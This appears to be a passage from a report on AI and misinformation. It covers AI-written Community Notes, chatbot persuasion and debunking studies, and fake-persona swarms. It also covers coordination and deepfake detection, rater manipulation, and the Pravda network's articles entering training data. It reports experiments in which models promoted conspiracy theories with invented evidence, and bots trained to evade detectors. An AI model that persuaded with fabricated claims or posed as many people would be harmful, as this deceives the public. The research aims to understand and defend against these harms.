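The success rate of AI notes has fallen as their volume has grown. In February 2026, all AI writers submitted 8,109 notes, and about 18% of AI notes were succeeding in that period. In June, X's writer alone submitted around 40,000, and about 9% succeeded. Differences in how deleted notes were counted may explain part of the fall. Still, AI writers seem to have covered the easier cases first, and a smaller share of notes will probably be helpful as volume grows further.

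### How much of a post's life is left

A note can affect only what happens after it appears. Suppose the rate at which people see and repost a claim halves every h hours. If the note appears after L hours, the share of that activity still to come is 2^(−L/h). With a six-hour delay, this share is 4% if the rate halves every 80 minutes and 71% if it halves every 12 hours.

A study by Slaughter and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. The table applies that figure to different delays before a note appears, assuming the effect is the same however old the post is.

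| Delay from post to visible note | Reposts still to come, h = 80 minutes | All reposts prevented, h = 80 minutes | Reposts still to come, h = 12 hours | All reposts prevented, h = 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59% | 27% | 94% | 43% |
| 6 hours | 4% | 2% | 71% | 33% |
| 9 hours | 0.9% | 0.4% | 59% | 27% |
| 15 hours | 0.04% | 0.02% | 42% | 19% |

The 80-minute figure is realistic for an ordinary post. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated that the median tweet gets half of its views in about 80 minutes. Posts that attract a note are unusual, and one that passes from one large account to another may keep getting views for much longer. The 12-hour figure is an assumption for such a post, and the rate of new views on real posts doesn't fall as smoothly as the formula implies.

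R Street's six-hour median understates the delay. It runs from when someone submits a note to the note's first verdict, whether helpful or unhelpful. It leaves out the time before anyone wrote the note and all the notes that never got a verdict, about 86% of those in the study. Adding the three hours that the median post takes to enter X's largest feed gives roughly nine hours. Direct measurements are longer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible helpful note, and noted that most views come in the first hours.

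Other published figures are much higher because they are averages, which a few very slow notes can raise sharply. Fortune (2025), citing a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, reported an average delay of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

AI gets notes written sooner, but they still take hours to be rated. On posts where X's AI writer and another writer both produced a lasting note, the AI was first 60% of the time. But R Street found that AI notes waited about as long to be rated as human notes, 6.0 hours against 6.3, though both waits had fallen to about five hours by early 2026. If rating takes six hours, even an AI that wrote a perfect note the instant a post went up would prevent only about 2% of the reposts of a post with an 80-minute half-life, and preventing more would require faster rating.

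Late notes still have some value because they can make authors reconsider. Another study that Miller and colleagues cite found that a note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post, though this matters little to someone posting from a disposable account. X also contacts people afterwards. *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers a plan to message users directly about notes, which appears to repeat something X already did. Whether a correction changes the minds of people who have already read the falsehood is a separate question.

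A 15-hour delay is tolerable for an influence campaign that takes weeks to build an audience, because readers who see a note on one post can be wary of the next. It is far too long for a forged recording released the evening before a vote.

### Scarce raters and missing agreement

The main shortage is of people to rate notes, and better-written notes don't help much if nobody rates them. DiResta found that 88% of notes were stuck waiting for more ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years. The share is even higher for politics. In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) collected notes on 78,698 posts about American politics and found that about 92% never got a verdict. They also built an AI system that works out what information a post is missing before it searches. Human evaluators preferred its notes to helpful human-written ones in 69% of comparisons.

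R Street estimated that if people rated the 7,040 AI notes in its data that had too few ratings, about 6,200 more would reach helpful status, more than doubling the AI's total. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate. Volunteers may skip a note because it isn't useful or because hardly anyone saw the post.

More collaboration between people and AI hasn't solved the problem either. Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted notes that contributors improve by sending in suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these collaborative notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, mostly because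 too few people took part.

An attacker can make this shortage worse. In R Street's data, AI notes received about 304 ratings for each one that succeeded, counting the ratings of notes that failed. The LKM operation published 8,913 articles on invented news sites. If it had put each one in a separate post on X, correcting them all at that rate would have taken about 2.7 million ratings, more than all the AI notes in R Street's study received in seven months. Few people read those articles, so few would have asked for a note. The calculation shows what would happen if AI made winning an audience as easy as it has made writing.

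On some subjects, more raters would not be enough because the two sides don't agree. In 2026, a rumour spread that someone had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election against Spencer Pratt. It started with an influencer's screenshot of the Associated Press results page during an update, and Elon Musk, who owns X, helped spread it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim, and that humans and AI programs submitted notes, none of which passed. ISD also found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.

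AI may help a little with this. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones, perhaps because AI writes in a more neutral tone. But the AI worked only on flagged posts, which weakens this comparison as it does R Street's overall one. Someone who wants to spread a divisive falsehood can still choose a subject on which one camp will reject any correction, and coordinated groups can try to manipulate the ratings.

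### What the notes never reach

An AI note writer can check a claim only once it has access to the facts. DiResta built one to correct rumours about the 2026 American midterm elections and found that state and local government websites often block automated readers. If an official explains an incident on Facebook, the bot cannot read the post and has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. When a rumour is new, somebody first has to find out what happened, which can be slow on election day because the people who know are busy running the election.

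Other platforms have weaker coverage. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its programme is new, and that on a given day it labels twice as many posts as the professional fact-checking programme it replaced. Mantzarlis's figures and Meta's can both be true if most of Meta's notes are on claims that AFP didn't check. The comparison covers only one fact-checker, so it doesn't measure how many falsehoods on Instagram go uncorrected overall. But it does show that the total number of notes is a poor measure of how well users are protected from false claims.

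Notes do poorly against fraud too, even when the fraud is public. The most prolific English-language contributor up to March 2025 was an apparently automated account that flagged cryptocurrency scams. Fortune reports that it submitted more than 43,000 notes, of which 3.1% went live. R Street found that the new AI writers mostly don't flag such scams. Notes also don't cover private messages, where fraudsters do most of their persuading.

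### Asking a chatbot instead

A chatbot avoids the delay by answering within seconds, but no raters review its answer. People on X now routinely tag Grok under posts to check them. Indicator describes research that found the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. Separately, Renault and colleagues found a substantial drop in the number of notes proposed. They had no evidence that Grok caused it, but speculated that people may be using AI as a substitute for Community Notes. If so, AI is drawing away people whom Community Notes needs to write and rate notes.

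A chatbot that searches the web probably has the same limits as DiResta's bot. It can't read an official page that blocks automated readers, and it can't determine what happened an hour ago if nobody has published an account of it.

Chatbot errors also face less scrutiny. People who disagree with each other must approve a note before the public sees it, but a chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked, and nobody else can catch a mistake.

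### Who runs the fact-checkers

Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from X. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the visible notes that month, and described the people behind such accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta showed that X ran the dominant accounts. Six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all helpful notes in September.

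X's AI note writer follows the same formal rules as the others. According to Miller and colleagues, it uses only the public interface, had to qualify, and has a daily quota that depends on its success. DiResta argues that X nevertheless has a large cost advantage because it runs its own models and reads its platform's posts for free, while outsiders must pay for both. Few volunteers could afford 240,000 drafts a month. She found that about 9% of its notes succeeded, a rate similar to that of the other leading bots, so note quality doesn't explain its dominance.

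X replies that human raters decide which notes people see. Miller and colleagues state the founding principle as "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X." *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a paper by academics and X staff, argues that letting AI write notes too can speed up the process without losing public trust, so long as people with diverse views have the final say. TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes* reported that when X announced the AI writers in July 2025, its vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, promised that AI would never rate notes, because models make mistakes and can be biased.

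The raters can veto notes from X's AI writer, and they turn down or ignore about nine in ten of those it submits. But they never see the drafts that X's own filters discard, which numbered about 200,000 in June. X could adjust those filters to protect an ally or avoid a subject, and the only sign would be notes that never appeared. DiResta reports no evidence that X has done this. X has published the writer's code and prompts, so outsiders can examine much of how it works, and anyone can still write a note on a post that the AI has skipped.

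The system also depends on X's continued interest. If the company switched off its six accounts, more than half of the helpful notes would disappear, and the number of human volunteers who could replace them has been falling.

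## Correcting beliefs when AI also persuades

A note under a post gives every reader the same few sentences. A chatbot might correct beliefs much better, because it can respond to each person's reasons for believing something and doesn't need volunteers to approve its replies. But people who want to spread falsehoods can use chatbots too, so a chatbot's value as a defence depends on whether it is more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones.

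### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought evidence could do little to change people's belief in conspiracy theories, because the belief meets a need for certainty or for feeling special. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier rebuttals had been too general. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which used their answers to generate rebuttals. This took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something else.

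Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about a fifth of its starting level each time. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who had argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The drop in belief had not significantly reversed two months later. The effect was weaker, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, who are probably the people a defender would most like to reach. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and the rest misleading.

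In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that a coding error had added stray rows to the study's public dataset and that the analysis had not screened participants as the paper described. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The fall in belief remained about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

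The method also works on politically charged beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried it on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Their confidence in the claims fell, especially among those who had been surest. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended it to much older prejudices. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes another experiment in which the arguments worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. So people seem to change their minds because of the arguments themselves, rather than because they grant a machine special authority.

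### The same method, used to mislead

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Those experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, including one the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. The fourth used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

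| Model and instructions | Fall in belief when the AI argued against | Rise in belief when it argued for | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent | 17.1 | 23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent | 25.3 | 16.1 | 88.6% |
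| Grok 4, allowed to invent | 18.5 | 20.9 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. The standard version followed instructions to mislead people as readily as the version without safeguards. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

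Corrections worked well. After people in the first experiment learned that the AI had misled them and a second conversation rebutted its false claims, their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from the researchers who had arranged the deception, and it covered every false claim. Real propagandists won't give a list of their false claims to the people trying to correct them. The experiments also can't show how long a false belief lasts uncorrected, because the researchers could not ethically leave people misled.

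### Does truth have an advantage?

There is a good argument that correction should keep pace with persuasion when both use AI. A true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it than a false one. If AI lets both sides produce as many arguments as they like with almost no effort, the quality of the evidence should decide which side persuades people.

The weak step is the assumption that listeners can judge the evidence. Someone in the middle of a conversation can't check a dozen unfamiliar facts, so an invented statistic may work as well as a real one. Most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were accurate, but they were selected to be suggestive and presented without context. Even under the accuracy rule, this raised belief a little. A fact-checker who goes through such an argument claim by claim may find no false claims.

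The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that an AI's persuasiveness depends most on how many apparent facts it presents. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people whom no model tried to persuade. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

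Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. A scoring model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. On open-weight models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For a chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

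Inaccuracy looks like a by-product here, not the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the conspiracy experiments, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a million facts will "eventually" run out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). This is mildly good news for defenders, since a chatbot that sticks to the truth loses little persuasive power as long as it has plenty of true things to say.

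Some other results do favour truth. In the first of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims beat false ones in conversation but not when people saw only a bare hint, which suggests that discussion helps people tell them apart. In a later experiment in the same paper, though, the advantage was statistically significant for human persuaders but not for AI ones. Perhaps people, unlike language models, find it hard to argue for something they know is false.

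*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) fits that explanation. Models outperformed humans who were paid to persuade more consistently when steering people to the wrong answer than when steering them to the right one, where only some models did better.

In these experiments, truth had some advantage with listeners, but not a dependable one. The advantage was large only when the model itself stuck to accurate claims, and an attacker can choose a model that doesn't. The scoring method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a version of GPT-4o. A small group can therefore have a persuasive chatbot that no company supervises. The chatbot may be more persuasive than anyone the group could hire, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based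 dialogue* (2026) found that AI outperformed a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions.

### Conversations and feeds

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part and then paid attention for several minutes. In a December 2025 Nature paper, Lin and colleagues used the same approach during real election campaigns, with chatbots that argued for one candidate. According to Waldron, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her two months before the 2024 American election, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point, and note that about a third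 of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

Those figures apply to people who had the conversation. Suppose 1% of an electorate talks to a campaign's chatbot and each of them moves 10 points. Average opinion moves 0.1 points, and about 0.03 points of that remain after a month if a third of the effect lasts. To shift average opinion more, the campaign would have to get far more people to talk to the chatbot.

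A feed reaches many more people, but it holds their attention for only seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective, which implies the written message still moved opinion by about 7 points. So a written message can persuade people without a conversation if they read it carefully, as they do in a paid survey but mostly don't while scrolling.

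Real conversations could also be more persuasive than the experimental ones. Participants in the election studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes the chatbot less persuasive. A law can require honest campaigns to disclose that intent, but someone running a covert chatbot will not do so.

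The need for a willing listener limits defenders as well. Believers in the 2024 experiments argued with the AI because they were in a study, and few would look for a debunking chatbot on their own. It's also unclear whether they would enjoy using one. In the first two of the 2026 experiments, people rated the AI that promoted their theory as more informative and less adversarial than the AI that challenged it, but a combined rating across all four experiments slightly favoured the AI that challenged it.

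On social media, what people share may matter more than what they privately believe. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after talking with the AI. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publicly post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any model. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public, perhaps because being wrong there has consequences for them. That caution would slow a falsehood that needs ordinary people to spread it, but not one that an attacker posts from fake accounts.

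### The few people or the few hours that matter

A broader objection is that misinformation matters much less than this research implies. On this view, most people see very little of it, and those who see a lot seek it out because they already agree with it. If so, more persuasive falsehoods would change few minds, leaving few false beliefs for better corrections to fix. The French agency's little-read network of fake news sites fits this view.

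The objection is strong against broad propaganda, but some attackers need to persuade only a few people. If a chatbot without safeguards talked to 1,000 people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory, and they responded as they did in the experiment, about 70 would move at least 40 points towards believing it. That many people would rarely decide an election, but might be enough for a group that wants a handful of recruits. The estimate should be treated with caution, because believing a theory is very different from acting on it, and the attacker would first have to find undecided people willing to talk.

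Other attackers need people to believe a false report for only a few hours, such as a claim that polling stations have closed or that an evacuation route is safe. In those cases, it doesn't help that most people rarely see misinformation or that a correction would last for two months. No study has tested chatbot debunking at that speed. The closest experiment, reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, took place in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024.

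### When the AI fact-checker is wrong

People also believe AI fact-checks that are mistaken. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which DeVerna and colleagues showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and expressed uncertainty about another 65%. The fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and the wrong verdicts made their beliefs less accurate.

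That model is now very old. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested chatbots that could search the web, and let people ask them as many questions as they liked about headlines from the previous six months. The results were more encouraging about AI helping people judge headlines, but wrong verdicts still shifted beliefs significantly.

Even a low error rate can make many of a fact-checker's warnings wrong if most of what people check is true. Suppose 5 headlines in 100 are false. A checker with the old ChatGPT's error rates would flag four or five of them, along with 19 true ones, so about four in five of its warnings would be wrong. A much better checker, which caught 95% of the false headlines and mislabelled only 2% of the true ones, would still be wrong in 29% of its warnings. If the sceptics are right that people see little misinformation, mistakes about true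 stories account for a larger share of AI fact-checking's effects.

Chatbots can also affirm a false claim when a user keeps repeating it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test of seven models in which a user repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of responses affirmed the statement, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it. If each response were independent, a user who repeated a false claim ten times would have about a 73% chance of the worst model affirming it at least once, and under a 1% chance with the best model.

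## Telling real people and recordings from fake ones

A claim is more convincing when many different people seem to believe it. Community Notes counts ratings, deliberation platforms count votes, and people scrolling through a feed get a rough idea of what others think. All of these signals become unreliable if one operator can pose as thousands of people. Faked recordings damage another kind of evidence, since a video used to be fairly good proof that something had happened.

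### One operator, many personas

Running fake accounts used to take a large staff, and much of the effort was wasted. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 American election. The research found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's posts, and it found no effect on opinions or turnout.

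Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes many of the limits on such work. They describe a "malicious AI swarm", a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim and adjust to how people respond. The operator sets the aim, and a language model writes posts in a distinct voice for each persona. One person could run thousands of personas around the clock. These personas could join unrelated communities and then appear to reach the same view independently. This might defeat even a bridging algorithm, because the operator could run personas on both sides of a disagreement.

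The paper is mostly a forecast, and LKM's fake commenters show that a crowd of personas doesn't guarantee an audience.

### Why similarity is becoming a weaker clue

Investigators usually find fake networks because the accounts post the same text or link, or post at the same moment. Language models make these similarities easy to avoid. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts already vary their timing and imitate the language of real communities. It suggests looking for changes in an account's behaviour over time, but a fake account that kept the same persona from the start might show none.

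In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much detection worsens. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram, covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels, so they knew which channels were fake. Each fake channel posted mostly ordinary news in a borrowed style, with the campaign's message mixed in.

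The table gives the AUC of three detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Sign of coordination | AUC when the campaign shows the sign | AUC when the campaign hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53, when each channel rewords the message |
| Simultaneous posts | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54, when posts are up to six hours apart |
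| Similar meaning | 1.00, at four campaign posts a day per channel | 0.87–0.94, at one post a day with vaguer claims |

The third detector converts every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even when they are in different languages. It found all the busy campaigns, including those that mixed Russian and English.

The detector would be little use to an analyst looking for quiet campaigns, even though its scores look respectable. In the hardest case, each fake channel made the claim in its own voice once a day. To catch 80% of those channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake channels among 195 real ones, that means 8 correct flags and about 32 false ones. An analyst who checked only the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one fake.

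The detector also wrongly flagged some groups of channels more often than others. It flagged about 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble each other even when they aren't coordinating. If a platform removed flagged channels automatically, it would silence some political communities far more than others.

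Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Every detector failed because the ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. The simulation exaggerates the problem because a single model wrote everything, but campaigns will probably become harder to spot as real people write more of their posts with AI. Some ordinary channels had also picked up the campaign's claims, and the detector flagged several of them as part of it.

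There are mathematical limits too. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, score each pair of accounts by how surprising the timing of their shared actions would be if they acted independently. A coordinated group appears as a block of high scores in a table of all pairs. If k of n accounts coordinate, an exhaustive search can detect the group once the average excess score within it is above roughly

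2 × √(ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, this threshold is about 1.75 for a group of 10 and 0.43 for a group of 100, so the smaller group can coordinate about four times as strongly before anyone can be sure of detecting it. The formula is only approximate at this size. An exhaustive search would take far too long, so usable methods often need a stronger signal. Combining four independent signs of equal strength, such as shared links, hashtags, replies and reposts, halves the threshold.

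Iannucci and colleagues also tested their methods on 26 known influence operations. The search nearly always returned a tight cluster of accounts, even when the cluster wasn't the operation. A suspicious-looking cluster is therefore weak evidence unless investigators have compared it with what independent users would produce.

People can help detect bots, but they miss many of them. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian et al., 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. Researchers had trained the bots to gain influence while avoiding an automated detector. Participants reported accounts they suspected, and the analysis gave more weight to reports from more accurate participants. About 67% of the accounts flagged this way were bots, but only 51% of all the bots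 were caught. Nobody reported 38 of the bots. Participants also didn't improve over the five days, though nobody told them which of their reports were right.

The best-balanced ready-made AI detector caught 60% of the bots, and 56% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Another flagged every account. Retraining the detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment improved them considerably, and combining them with human reports worked better than either alone. But a defender facing a new campaign has no labelled accounts from it.

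Some published results are much better. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding and Han, 2026) reports an F1 score of 87.3%. F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The second share depends heavily on how common fakes are in the test data, so a detector with a high F1 score may score lower on a platform where fakes are much rarer.

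### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1% of a platform's accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real accounts. Out of 10,000 accounts, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so about 85% of its flags are false alarms.

Catching every fake would barely help, since 83% of the flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would help much more, lowering the share of wrong flags to 35%. A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, both checks would flag 81 fakes and about 25 real accounts, so 23% of the remaining flags would be wrong. Two detectors that both look for similar wording would do worse, because they would tend to flag the same news aggregators.

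How a platform responds to a flag should depend on how much a mistake would harm a real user. An extra check takes them a minute, but a ban can deprive them of their audience or livelihood. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting users choose to label or hide posts that a detector rates as suspicious. They warn that a swarm could manipulate such a system through false reports, and that attackers can discredit real people by accusing them of being bots.

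### Checking recordings

Detectors for AI-generated video and images face the same problem with false alarms, and many catch very few fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven video detectors, each set to flag 5% of real videos by mistake. On average, they caught between 6.0% and 7.5% of videos from open-source generators and between 2.8% and 6.4% from closed ones. Flagging 5% of videos at random would catch 5% of the fakes, so a warning from one of these detectors is almost no evidence that a video is fake.

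Research detectors for images did little better when *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested them on recent AI images. None caught more than 13.5% of the fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate, or more than 3.8% at a 1% rate. Several did worse than guessing because they tended to rate real photographs as more suspicious than AI images.

Commercial detectors appear to be better, though the evidence is older. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy in a test on fakes shared on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost about half of their AUC compared with earlier benchmarks. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the commercial results in that test were well below what the vendors advertise.

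*Reality Perception Gap* (2026) helps explain why detectors do so much worse outside the laboratory. Some detectors rely on faint patterns of camera noise, which social media platforms erase when they compress uploaded videos. The autofocus and shutter of an ordinary phone can also disturb these patterns, causing false alarms on real footage. Other detectors use AI models that interpret what a video shows. These miss more of the fakes that would matter most in an emergency, those showing war, crime, accidents and disasters, because genuine footage of such events is often blurred and chaotic too.

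False alarms also help people dismiss authentic recordings. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites evidence that warnings about manipulated media can make people more likely to call a real clip fake without making them better at spotting fakes.

Watermarks let software identify AI-made content without guessing. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, adds a pattern to an image that people can't see but matching software can detect. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced a portal that checks for the mark in content made with Google's AI. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, explains that anyone can now give an image or video to Google's Gemini chatbot and ask whether AI made it. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in 2026, but its scheme covers only its own products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

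If the software finds a watermark, the image almost certainly came from a participating company's tool. An image with no detected watermark could still be AI-generated, because an attacker can use an open-weight image generator that adds no mark, and the EBU notes that some tools claim to remove SynthID. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from 13 AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

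Signed provenance records, by contrast, can help show that a genuine recording is genuine. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made or edited a file, so that software can detect later changes. OpenAI concedes in *Advancing content provenance* that people can remove these records, and that uploads, resizing or screenshots can destroy them. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a scene wasn't staged. Signed records are most useful to organisations that expect forgeries of their material, such as broadcasters and election offices, because these organisations can publish signed originals for others to check.

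Most people will see this information only if platforms display it. For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found in March 2026 that every platform except Instagram had improved. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. The auditors used well-known generators and did not try to hide where the material came from, so a forger could expect fewer labels.

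These checks do little against a forged recording released the evening before a vote. A forger can use tools that don't add watermarks, and most genuine recordings have no signature, so the absence of either doesn't show whether a recording is real. People who know where the speaker was when it was supposedly made may be able to tell sooner than any software.

### Attacks on the tools themselves

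A propagandist can also target the fact-checkers. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they wanted to protect, and often submitted their own notes saying no correction was needed. On 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts, visible notes disappeared more often than usual. Nobody knows who ran the operation. Some of its objections were reasonable, and some of the notes might have disappeared anyway.

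*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. Some raters were made to mark down only the good notes that leaned to one political side. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, none of the targeted side's good notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. In more polarised populations, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

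X's algorithm ignores people whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. In a version of the simulation where the bad raters didn't coordinate, this filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of all raters. By then they were influencing the verdicts, so their ratings looked accurate.

X has more than one million raters, so controlling 5% of them would take over 50,000 accounts, which seems beyond a small group. But the median human-written note in Li and Bakker's trial received only 51 ratings, so five accounts could supply about a tenth of them. This may be why such a small group appeared to have some success in Britain. The comparison is rough, because the simulation spread its bad raters across many notes and X often changes its algorithm.

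Attackers can also plant false articles on the web for AI systems to find. A chatbot may retrieve them when it searches for an answer, or a developer may include them in a new model's training data. The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites that few people visit. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for its articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of Pravda's English pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

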